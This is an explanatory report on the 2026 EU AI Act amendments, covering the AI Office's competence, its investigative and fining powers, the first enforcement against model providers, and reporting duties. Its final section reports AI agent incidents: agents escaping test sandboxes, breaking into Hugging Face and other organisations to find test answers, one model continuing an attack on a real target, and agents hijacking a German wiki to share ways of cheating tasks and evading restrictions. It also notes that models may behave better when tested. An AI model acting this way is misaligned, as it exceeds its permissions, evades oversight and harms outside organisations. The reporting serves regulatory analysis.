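The member states negotiated in the Council, chaired by Cyprus. The Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), dated 12 February, extended the AI Office's competence to cases in which two companies of the same undertaking make the model and the system. Without this change, a developer could have avoided the Office's supervision by moving its chatbot to a subsidiary. The same draft also narrowed the Office's competence by leaving AI in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply,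 to national authorities.

The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) explains the presidency's third draft, which in March extended the exceptions to law enforcement, border management, judicial authorities and financial institutions. The draft also required a national authority to assist whenever the Office needs access to a public body's data or AI system. The reason given in the final recital is that some sectors already have specialised supervisors. That is convincing for banks, but governments probably also disliked the idea of Commission officials inspecting the systems of their own police and courts.

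Governments also limited the Commission's freedom to decide how to use its new competence. Under the proposal, the Commission would have defined the Office's enforcement powers later in an implementing act, which is secondary legislation that it adopts itself. The Council instead wrote the powers into the law. In the final text, implementing acts cover only procedural matters such as time limits and access to the case file.

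Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that the first Council draft obliged the Office to open proceedings whenever it reasonably suspected a breach, while the second only allowed it to. A small team needs to be able to choose its cases. But because the Office's competence is exclusive, no national authority can enforce the AI Act against a chatbot's provider if the Office decides not to.

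### Parliament and the final deal

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, led the work in the European Parliament, which adopted its amendments on 26 March. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital laws, dates the provisional agreement with the Council to 7 May and records a vote in Parliament of 423 to 57 in favour. Parliament voted on the agreed text on 16 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026). It adopted none of the amendments tabled by two groups on the right, Patriots for Europe and the European Conservatives and Reformists. The Council approved the agreed text on 29 June.

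The final law requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources for enforcement. The Council's papers of February and March do not mention this clause, so it probably came from Parliament. The clause partly answers the complaint that the 2024 Act required governments to fund their authorities properly but did not require the same for the AI Office. Its force is limited because it applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", in which Parliament and the Council set the EU's budget each year.

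### What the AI Office supervises now

In the amended Article 75(1), the European Union's lawmakers made the AI Office exclusively competent for two groups of systems:

- systems based on a general-purpose AI model, if the same provider, or providers in the same undertaking, developed both the model and the system;
- systems that are, or are integrated into, a designated very large online platform or search engine, whoever developed them.

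The first group has four exceptions, which stay with national authorities:

- systems related to the products in Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys;
- systems in the critical infrastructure category of Annex III;
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions provide, as far as they fall under Article 74(6);
- systems in Annex III for the administration of justice.

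The third exception is badly drafted. It refers to Article 74(6), which concerns only financial institutions, so read literally, the exception would never apply to police and border authorities. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, sensibly applies that reference only to financial institutions. But the guide also describes the exception as covering systems that police *use*, whereas the law covers systems that police *provide*. Police forces buy most of their software and rarely train general-purpose models, so the exception would hardly ever apply to them.

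The four exceptions do not apply to the second group. If a marketplace with "very large" status offers its customers a tool that decides whether they can buy on credit, the AI Office supervises the tool's provider, even though a financial regulator might know more about lending. Supervision is therefore more centralised for AI on these platforms than for any other AI.

For both groups, the Office also supervises deployers, but only if they are the system's provider or belong to the same undertaking as the provider. All other businesses and public bodies that use AI stay under national supervision. Member states therefore still supervise most of those the Act regulates, because a popular chatbot has one provider and may have hundreds of thousands of professional users.

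### Eight examples

In each of these examples, the AI Office alone supervises the general-purpose model, if there is one. The table shows who supervises the system or its use.

| Example | Supervisor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | AI Office | OpenAI develops the model and the chatbot |
| A start-up's hiring tool on a rented model | National authority | Different companies develop the model and the tool |
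| An employer using ChatGPT to screen applicants | National authority for the employer, AI Office for OpenAI | The employer is an outside deployer |
| AI answers in Google Search | AI Office | They are part of a very large search engine |
| A start-up's shopping assistant in a very large marketplace | AI Office for the start-up | The assistant is part of a very large platform |
| Microsoft Copilot on an OpenAI model | Probably national authorities, but the AI Office for Copilot in Bing | Microsoft and OpenAI are probably separate undertakings |
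| A model developer's own medical device | National authority | Annex I exception |
| A model developer's own police analysis tool | Probably the AI Office for the developer, national authority for the police | The police use the tool but do not provide it |

An employer that uses ChatGPT to rank job applicants may become a provider, because the Act treats whoever turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one as the provider of that system. National authorities would still supervise the employer, since it did not develop the model, but from December 2027 it would have a provider's much heavier duties. Under the amendment, OpenAI would have to help the employer with documentation and technical access, unless OpenAI had clearly specified that customers must not turn ChatGPT into a high-risk system. If ChatGPT itself were at fault, the national authority could stop the employer from using it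 this way, but only the AI Office could order OpenAI to change it.

The start-up that makes the shopping assistant moves from national supervision to the AI Office because of where its product appears. The marketplace that uses the assistant may stay under national supervision, because it is a deployer and belongs to a different undertaking. The AI Office would then supervise the small company and a national authority the large one, which the lawmakers probably did not intend. If the marketplace offers the assistant under its own name, it probably becomes the provider and comes under the AI Office.

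The amendment does not define "undertaking". Under EU competition law, two companies generally count as one undertaking if one has decisive influence over the other. A minority stake can give a company that influence in some cases, but Microsoft's stake in OpenAI probably does not. If so, national authorities would supervise Copilot, and several could investigate it at once because the Act has no lead authority. If Microsoft replaced OpenAI's model with its own, the AI Office would take over, although customers might not notice any difference. It is unclear from the text who would supervise a product that sends some questions to its owner's model and others to a competitor's.

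The 2024 text gave the AI Office powers over any system built on the developer's own model, including medical devices. The amendment removed medical devices from those powers. The difficult cases are general chatbots that answer questions about health. Software normally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis. A developer would therefore deal with the AI Office if it markets a health feature as general information, and with a national authority if it promises a diagnosis.

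If a company such as Mistral built an analysis tool for detectives on its own model, the AI Office would probably supervise the company, and a national authority would supervise the police. On AKOS's broader reading, the national authority would supervise both. The exception for courts avoids this ambiguity because it depends on the system's purpose, not on who provides it. Member states therefore still supervise an AI research assistant for judges, even if a model developer sells it.

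The division between the AI Office and national authorities is clearer than it was in 2024, particularly for chatbots sold by the company that developed the underlying model. But which of them supervises a system still depends more on who built it than on how dangerous it is.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75*, which sets the old and new texts side by side, shows that lawmakers left the second paragraph as it was. National authorities must therefore still cooperate with the AI Office in evaluating systems such as ChatGPT that people can use directly for a high-risk purpose, although the Office now has exclusive competence over ChatGPT's provider. The two paragraphs fit together best if national authorities contribute evidence about ChatGPT and the Office takes the decisions, while for a similar assistant on a rented model the national authority decides.

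### How national authorities stay involved

The amendment creates several links between the AI Office and national authorities. The Office's exclusive competence would work badly if national authorities learned nothing about the systems they no longer supervise and could not report problems with those systems.

Providers of high-risk systems that the Office supervises must report serious incidents to the Office. The Office then promptly passes the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the incident happened. If a system from a company based in Ireland harms someone in Portugal, the Irish authority receives the information, but no rule guarantees that the Portuguese authority does. Under the ordinary procedure, which applies to systems under national supervision, the provider reports to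 the country where the incident happened.

Before banning, restricting or recalling a system, the Office must notify the authority responsible for each market affected. It must also consult national authorities "where appropriate", but they cannot block the decision.

A national authority that suspects a breach can send the Office a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact. The authority must name the company, describe the facts and the provisions concerned, and give solid reasons for its suspicion. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months. In its reply, the Office only has to explain whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, why. The Office has no deadline for finishing an investigation.

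Four months is a long wait for that answer. When the Grok images spread in early 2026, authorities in three cities took up the case within weeks. The procedure is still better than the one for models, where the Commission has no deadline. National authorities might therefore do better to complain about a chatbot than about the model inside it, even when they suspect the model is the cause of the problem.

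Countries that have not named a single point of contact cannot use this route. A separate sentence in Article 75a lets an authority ask the Office to assess a suspected breach, without mentioning a contact point or a deadline. That sentence may give those countries another route, or it may be left over from an earlier draft.

Members of the public have no right to complain to the AI Office about a model, but the Office can now investigate a system after a complaint from anyone who suspects a breach, as a national authority can. Someone with a complaint about ChatGPT therefore does not have to work out whether the fault is in the model or the product.

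### Requests and inspections

Articles 75a to 75d set out how the Office investigates the companies it supervises. They apply only to AI systems, because the Act has separate provisions for AI models.

The Office can ask a company for information by simple request or by formal decision. The company does not have to answer a simple request, but it risks a fine if it gives incorrect or misleading information. If the Office asks by formal decision, an incomplete answer can also lead to a fine, and the company can challenge the decision in the Court of Justice. In both cases, the Office sends a copy to the national authority where the company is based. The Office can also order a company to give access to a system, explain how it works and keep relevant data.

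The Office may inspect a company remotely or on site. Its officials can enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms or files. They must tell the national authority before an inspection, but the article does not require them to warn the company. Agence Europe compares these powers to those in competition law, which the Commission has long used to search companies suspected of running cartels.

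The right to enter applies only to premises in the Union. Several of the largest developers do their main research in the United States, so an inspector in Dublin or Paris may find few of the engineers who trained the model. For those companies, remote inspections and orders to provide access will probably be more useful.

If a company obstructs AI Office officials during an on-site inspection, the national authority must assist them and, where appropriate, call the police. The Office can also ask a national authority to carry out an inspection on its behalf, under that country's law.

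If national law requires a judge to authorise an inspection, the Office must apply for that authorisation. The judge checks that the planned measures are not arbitrary or excessive, and may ask why the Office suspects a breach and how serious the suspected breach is. But the judge may not decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand information from the Office's file. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the Office's decision.

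The Office can use what it learns only to enforce the AI Act. But the Act includes the rules for models, so documents about ChatGPT could help the Office investigate the model behind it. This is one of the advantages of having a single supervisor.

### Commitments, fines and safeguards

A company under investigation can offer commitments, such as adding a filter or changing how it tests a product. The Office can make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the decision rested on false or incomplete information from the company. Commitments can fix a problem faster than a dispute, but they may leave unresolved whether the company broke the law, so other companies learn less from the case.

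Before the Office finds a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings and explain the measures it is considering. In its final decision, it can order changes and impose a fine. The maximum fine for the banned practices is the same as under national enforcement, and for any other breach of the Act by these companies it is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Unlike national authorities, the Office does not have to wait for a national parliament to pass rules on penalties.

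The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company complies. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, could owe up to €5 million for each day of delay. Fines and penalties go into the EU budget. Separately, once the Office has won a case, it can recover the full cost of its work, including staff costs, from the company that broke the rules, which could help a small office.

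The safeguards include the right to be heard, access to the case file and review by the Court of Justice, but companies cannot see the Office's correspondence with national authorities. The Council's February draft expressly protected confidential legal advice and journalistic material from the Office's demands. The final text has no such clause, but it binds the Office to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court of Justice also already protects legal advice from outside lawyers in competition cases.

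The Office must publish its decisions on commitments, breaches and fines, with the names of the companies. It does not have to announce requests for information or the opening of an investigation, so when it publishes nothing, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is investigating anyone. The general time limit for imposing a fine is five years from the end of the breach.

### Approval before sale

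Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for the outside conformity assessment that some high-risk systems under its supervision must pass before sale.

Few systems will need this approval. Most products that require an outside assessment are in Annex I, which the first exception generally leaves to the member states. In Annex III, only biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, can require an outside assessment, and they do not need one if the provider has fully applied the official technical standards. The systems most likely to need approval are therefore biometric systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model and regulated products inside very large platforms.

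The final law requires the Office to delegate the assessments to notified bodies. The Commission's proposal would have let it choose between delegating them and carrying them out itself. The notified body acts on the Commission's behalf, the provider pays it directly, and the Commission can withdraw the task at once if the body does it badly. The Office therefore does not need to build laboratories, but it will gain less experience of testing products.

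It also makes the Commission depend on the member states again, because only national notifying authorities can approve notified bodies. But one well-equipped body could serve the whole Union, so the Commission does not need all 27 member states to be ready.

The AI Office may also set up a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies test unfinished systems under a supervisor's guidance. The Commission expects it to be fully operational in 2028. Small companies get priority, but only systems under the Office's supervision can take part. Few small companies train general-purpose models, so most could join only with a product for a very large platform. A start-up whose hiring tool runs on another company's model would have to apply to a national sandbox. Each member state must have one running, alone or with other states, by August 2027.

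## August 2026: enforcement against model providers begins

The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties did. On 20 July, the Commission had adopted Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which sets out the detailed procedure for testing models and the steps that lead to a fine. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Two weeks later, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information.

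The AI Office still prefers to begin with an informal compliance dialogue. The Commission does not have to use its formal powers in a fixed order, but it can use some of them only under certain conditions.

### How a case can begin

The 60 independent experts on the Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, they need reason to suspect either that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must state the facts and the Panel's reasons, and can include information the Panel gathered itself.

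At least a simple majority of the members, or 31 of the 60, must agree to send an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The reason given in the recital is that an alert can have serious implications for a provider. The rule makes a frivolous alert very unlikely, but a majority is hard to reach on a new model that only a few members may have had time to examine. After an alert, the Commission may use its powers to look into the matter once it has informed the European AI Board, but it is not obliged to.

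The AI Office can also hear of problems from companies, employees and the public. As enforcement began, it opened three reporting channels, which the European Commission described in its notice of 3 August:

| Channel | Who can use it | Whom the report can concern |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | Providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
| Whistleblower Tool | People who work with a provider | Providers of AI systems or general-purpose models |
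| Downstream channel | Companies that build systems on a general-purpose model | The provider of that model |

The Complaint Tool does not cover models, so an independent researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in one has no obvious way to report it. The researcher could complain about the developer's own chatbot, if the flaw shows up there, or try to interest members of the Scientific Panel.

Complaints through the downstream channel can concern a model's documentation, its provider's copyright policy or its cybersecurity, as 高 explains. If the Commission opens proceedings after such a complaint, it must hear the complainant before closing them. The maker of a hiring tool may still hesitate to report a supplier that it cannot easily replace. The AI Office promises to keep reports confidential, but a provider might guess from the facts alone who complained.

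The whistleblower channel may be the most valuable of the three, because an employee can report what the company left out of a compliance dialogue, such as a failed safety test.

### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that the Act already requires it to keep, and for anything else needed to assess whether the provider complies. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information that the panel needs for its work.

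A request for information must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act sets no minimum deadline. The company can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes, and the Commission then considers whether an extension would harm the investigation.

The provider "shall supply the information requested". Its lawyers may send the answers, but the provider remains responsible for any mistakes. It can therefore break the law by answering carelessly, even if its model complies with every other rule.

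### Testing a model

Before evaluating a model, the AI Office must consult the Board and have one of the two grounds given in the European Commission's *Article 92*. The first is to check whether the provider complies with the Act when the information it has supplied is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks, but only for models in the systemic-risk class. On the second ground, the Commission does not have to ask questions first or suspect a breach, so a provider that has fully answered every request for information may still have to give testers access to its model.

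The Act mentions access through an API (the software connection that paying customers use) and access to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much further. The Commission can also demand:

- internal access at the company;
- the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
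- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it.

Access can be as broad as that of the provider's own employees. This would presumably cover versions of a model without the usual refusals, if the company keeps them. Testers who see only the public version may learn that it refuses to help with a cyberattack, but not how capable it would be if someone got round the refusal. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, and the ability to change the system's state could help testers deal with this.

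The Commission must choose a level of access that suits the purpose of the evaluation, so it cannot demand a model's weights to answer a question it could answer through an ordinary API. Its decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. It can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, so a company cannot comply by offering one too slow for thousands of tests.

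The Commission can require a provider to switch off logging that would record what the testers do, but only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. With such logs, the provider could read the testers' prompts and train the model to pass those particular tests.

None of this adds to the AI Office's technical staff, so outside experts will probably do much of the testing. The Commission can select them through an open call, from a standing list based on such a call, or through ordinary procurement. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, which is likely to be quickest in an urgent case.

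When it judges an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with the provider or any of its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must also declare any interests and keep sensitive information secure. These rules are sensible, but they could shrink an already small pool of qualified experts, because people often learn to test advanced models by working for the companies that make them. However, the regulation does not say that a contract with one of these companies disqualifies an expert.

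The provider can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. It may also do so if the expert's independence is in serious doubt or the expert fails to protect confidential information.

### Orders to change or remove a model

The European Commission's *Article 93* uses the polite word "request" for what are in effect orders, since a provider that ignores one can receive a fine. The Commission can ask a provider to:

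- comply with the general duties of model providers, including the duty of companies outside the EU to appoint a representative there;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about it;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The first option covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. If a leading developer releases a model without assessing its systemic risks, the Commission can fine the company for the breach. But before ordering the company to reduce the risks under the second option, the AI Office must consult the Board, test the model and find serious cause for concern.

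The third option is the most drastic but has the fewest written conditions. The Commission only has to find it "necessary and appropriate". A court would still expect the measure to be proportionate, and a recall would be hard to defend if a smaller change would have solved the problem.

In product-safety law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers products customers already have. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do both by cutting off access from the EU. If people have downloaded a model, its provider can take down its own copy but cannot retrieve theirs. The threat of recall is therefore stronger against companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep the weights of their leading models private, than against developers that publish theirs.

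A recall would also hurt companies that have done nothing wrong, such as the maker of a hiring tool that runs on the model. The procedural rights discussed below belong to the model's provider, so the toolmaker has no guaranteed hearing. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) advises European developers to build their products so that they can switch models without rebuilding the rest.

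The AI Office may begin a structured dialogue with a provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Many cases will probably end this way, because both the provider and the AI Office would prefer that the provider design the fix.

### The provider's right to respond

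Article 94, on procedural rights, is a single sentence. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*, it applies an existing article of product-safety law to model providers, with the necessary adjustments. Under that article, reproduced in *Article 18 Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, notify the company without delay and explain how the company can challenge it. Before taking the measure, the authority must give the company at least 10 working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.

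In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission must make a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

This power may be open to challenge. Articles 90 to 94 and Article 101 do not mention interim measures, and an implementing regulation is supposed to fill in the details of a law, not add to it. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the regulation only sets out how to do so quickly. A company that suddenly lost access to the EU market would have a strong reason to contest that argument in court.

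### How the Commission reaches a fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines on four grounds, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently:

- it broke the relevant rules of the Act;
- it failed to comply with a request for information, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- it failed to carry out a measure under Article 93;
- it refused access to a model for an evaluation.

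The Commission opens proceedings when it is considering a fine, although it can ask questions and test the model before then. After opening proceedings, it must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to send a written reply of no more than 50 pages, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. Each page can contain up to 4,700 characters, which allows roughly 40,000 words in total, and supporting evidence does not count towards the limit. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing.

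Once the provider has the preliminary findings, it can ask to see the Commission's file. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions, but they may not share it with the provider that hired them. This lets the defence check the evidence without giving the provider its competitors' secrets. Even the outside team cannot see the internal papers of the Commission, the Board, the Scientific Panel or the national authorities.

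The outside experts must tell the Commission if they later take a job with the provider or a competitor, up to three years after the investigation ends. Technical staff in the industry change employers often, so this requirement could deter some of the best people from accepting the work.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case with a decision. It can reopen the case, for instance if the company gave misleading information or breaks its commitments, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

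The table brings together the main time limits in the Act, the implementing regulation and the article borrowed from product-safety law.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Answering a request for information | Set in each request |
| Giving access to a model | Set in each decision |
| Responding before an order | At least 10 working days, unless urgent |
| Replying to preliminary findings | At least 21 days |
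| Objecting when the Commission plans to disclose a claimed business secret | One week |
| Imposing a fine | Five years from the end of the breach |
| Collecting a fine | Five years from the final decision |

The five-year limit for imposing a fine restarts each time the Commission takes a step in its investigation, such as requesting information or inviting the company to a structured dialogue. The Commission must finish within ten years in total, not counting time spent in court.

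### What a fine could cost

For a breach of the model rules, the maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Take a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion that sells access to its own model and also runs a chatbot on it:

- If it breaks the rules for models, for example by failing to assess systemic risks, the ceiling is 3% of €20 billion, or €600 million.
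- If its chatbot breaks one of the Act's bans, the ceiling is 7%, or €1.4 billion.
- If it defies a decision about the chatbot, the Commission can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Dividing €20 billion by 365 gives €54.8 million a day, and 5% of that is about €2.7 million.

At the full daily rate, the company would owe €600 million after 219 days. The number of days is the same for any company large enough for the 3% ceiling to apply, because both amounts depend on turnover.

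The law is less clear about daily penalties for model providers. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" among the factors that determine the amount, and the implementing regulation mentions one in its limitation rules. Neither sets a rate or expressly allows the Commission to impose one on a model provider. The Commission can therefore impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to change a chatbot, but perhaps not on one that refuses to hand over the model behind it. A company of this size might rather pay a single fine than give outsiders its weights, although refusing could also lead the Commission to restrict the model.

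The fixed maximum of €15 million applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million and is harsh on small ones. Under the ordinary penalty rules for AI systems, start-ups and other small companies face the lower of the two maximums, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a compliance vendor's guide. Article 101 has no such exception. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could face at most €300,000 for breaking the transparency rules with its chatbot, but up to €15 million for a breach as a model provider. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so the start-up is unlikely to pay close to the maximum.

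Large groups may argue about whose turnover counts. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover and does not mention the undertaking the provider belongs to. The difference would be large for a model developer that earns little but has a rich parent company.

Ceilings are also a poor guide to actual fines. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made during the case or under the Code of Practice, so signing the Code may lower a fine.

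### The first requests, 24 August 2026

Press reports give several dates for the Commission's first use of these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to Monday 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so it had direct experience of the process. The date fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said the powers had first been used that week.

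The later dates are announcement dates. Virkkunen publicly confirmed the requests on 29 August, according to *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (张, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu. The Commission told journalists on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

The requests covered two subjects. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Euractiv reports that the Commission chose developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Some of those without a summary may not be in breach yet, because developers have until August 2027 to publish one for models released before August 2025.

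Some developers of the most advanced models received further questions about safety and security. Mätzler says that these concerned the duties in Article 55. According to Virkkunen, the Commission wanted to know:

- how the companies protect their models, both digitally and physically, against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
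- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

These are reasonable first questions because outsiders can't easily find the answers. Anyone can test a public chatbot for harmful responses, but only the developer can explain who has access to the model's weights.

The Commission did not name the recipients. 张 lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, but this is doubtful. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the request for information did not go to every provider, because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some of them for months. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, likewise reports that the requests went mainly to companies without such informal contact. The Commission has said it is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had written to them.

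Sparing companies that already talk to the AI Office from formal requests saves work on both sides and rewards cooperation. But the fines for misleading information appear to cover only answers to formal requests, so a developer that gives a misleadingly favorable account in an informal dialogue takes less legal risk than a smaller company answering a formal request. If the largest developers received no formal requests, the Commission has the least legal protection against being misled by the companies whose information it most needs.

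### What a "simple request" requires

According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information" but were not as simple as that suggests. The title is also legally confusing, because a company does not have to answer a simple request about an AI system, while Article 91, which covers models, requires the provider to supply the information. Pisonero Hernández reported that Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament in June that such requests would be mandatory from August.

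A provider that received one of the August letters therefore had to answer it accurately and completely. Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't respond, the Commission sends a second request and can impose a fine if the company ignores that too. Read literally, Article 101 allows a fine as soon as a provider ignores the first letter, so the second is best understood as an optional warning. The Commission can fine a provider for a false answer without such a warning.

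### Has anything followed?

The requests are a preliminary step, and The Star notes that a formal investigation may or may not follow. On 11 September, after further reports about OpenAI's AI agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen, who quotes him, notes that the Commission had not previously talked about recalls in connection with specific incidents.

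Regnier also called the AI Act "fully enforced", but the rules for high-risk systems did not yet apply, and several member states had no authority to enforce the rest. The claim was more accurate for models, since the Commission had all its powers and had begun to use the mildest of them. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable, and points out that a restriction could be much narrower, making only certain versions or functions of a model unavailable in the EU.

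No model evaluation, order under Article 93 or fine on a model provider appears to have become public by early December 2026. Writing on 2 December, more than three months after the letters, Mätzler still treated the requests as the main sign of active enforcement.

The absence of fines shows little, because companies needed time to answer, and a fine requires preliminary findings and at least 21 days for a reply. The Commission's first fine on X under the Digital Services Act took two years. The absence of a known evaluation shows a little more, because the Commission can test a systemic-risk model without first finding a breach, and the summer's incidents gave it good reasons to do so.

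The AI Office may also have begun work that is not yet public. Decisions about AI systems must be published, but Article 101 sets no such duty for decisions about model providers. It requires the Commission only to inform the Board of fines, "as appropriate". The implementing regulation adds no duty to publish either, but it lets companies mark the business secrets in a Commission decision, which suggests that the Commission expects to publish some decisions. A request for access to a model could still remain confidential for months, particularly if the company cooperates.

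## July to December 2026: the AI agent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Between 21 July and 5 September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems or taken over a website. Neither company had intended this. Most of the known incidents happened while the companies were testing models, including some they had never released, so it is disputed whether the AI Act applies.

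### What the companies disclosed

The best-known victim is Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with fewer safeguards than it uses in its public products. The agents were not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they got online, cooperated through channels the company had not approved and broke into Hugging Face, largely to find answers to the test. The agents obtained some private data and login details.

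An internal research model did most of this. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents with forbidden internet access, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

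OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left a connection open. In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while a newer research model stopped. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

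Outsiders brought the third case to light. Reuters reported on 4 September (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*) that OpenAI agents had turned DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, into a message board. From May they used it to exchange ways of cheating on tasks and avoiding OpenAI's restrictions. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups. Two researchers found more than 15,000 edits while searching the internet for signs of such behaviour.

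OpenAI had known about the German site for weeks, according to Reuters' sources. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, criticised OpenAI for not disclosing the incident. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September but disputed that the agents' tampering with the site amounted to attempted hacking.

| | Hugging Face | Three organisations | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
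| Developer | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Start | July 2026 | April 2026 or later | May 2026 |
| Models | Mainly an unreleased research model, also GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model | Not disclosed |
| Who linked it to the developer | OpenAI | Anthropic | Outside researchers |
| Known effect in the EU | Some customers affected | Not disclosed | German site taken over |

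### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They must do so "without undue delay", but the article sets no fixed deadline. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

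The Code of Practice, which both companies have signed in full, adds reporting deadlines. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, these are five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

Both companies told the Commission about the first two sets of incidents before they told the public, according to an official quoted by Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and published them on 30 July, so it briefed the Commission within about five days. OpenAI did so within a day of tracing the Hugging Face attack to its agents. If those briefings count as reports, and the deadline runs from the day a company learns of its model's involvement, both were probably on time.

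The German case is less clear. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* quotes Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, confirming on 7 September that a report had arrived. Regnier would not say when OpenAI had sent it. If OpenAI learned of the incident in August and reported it only after the press found out, it would be hard to argue that it did so "without undue delay".

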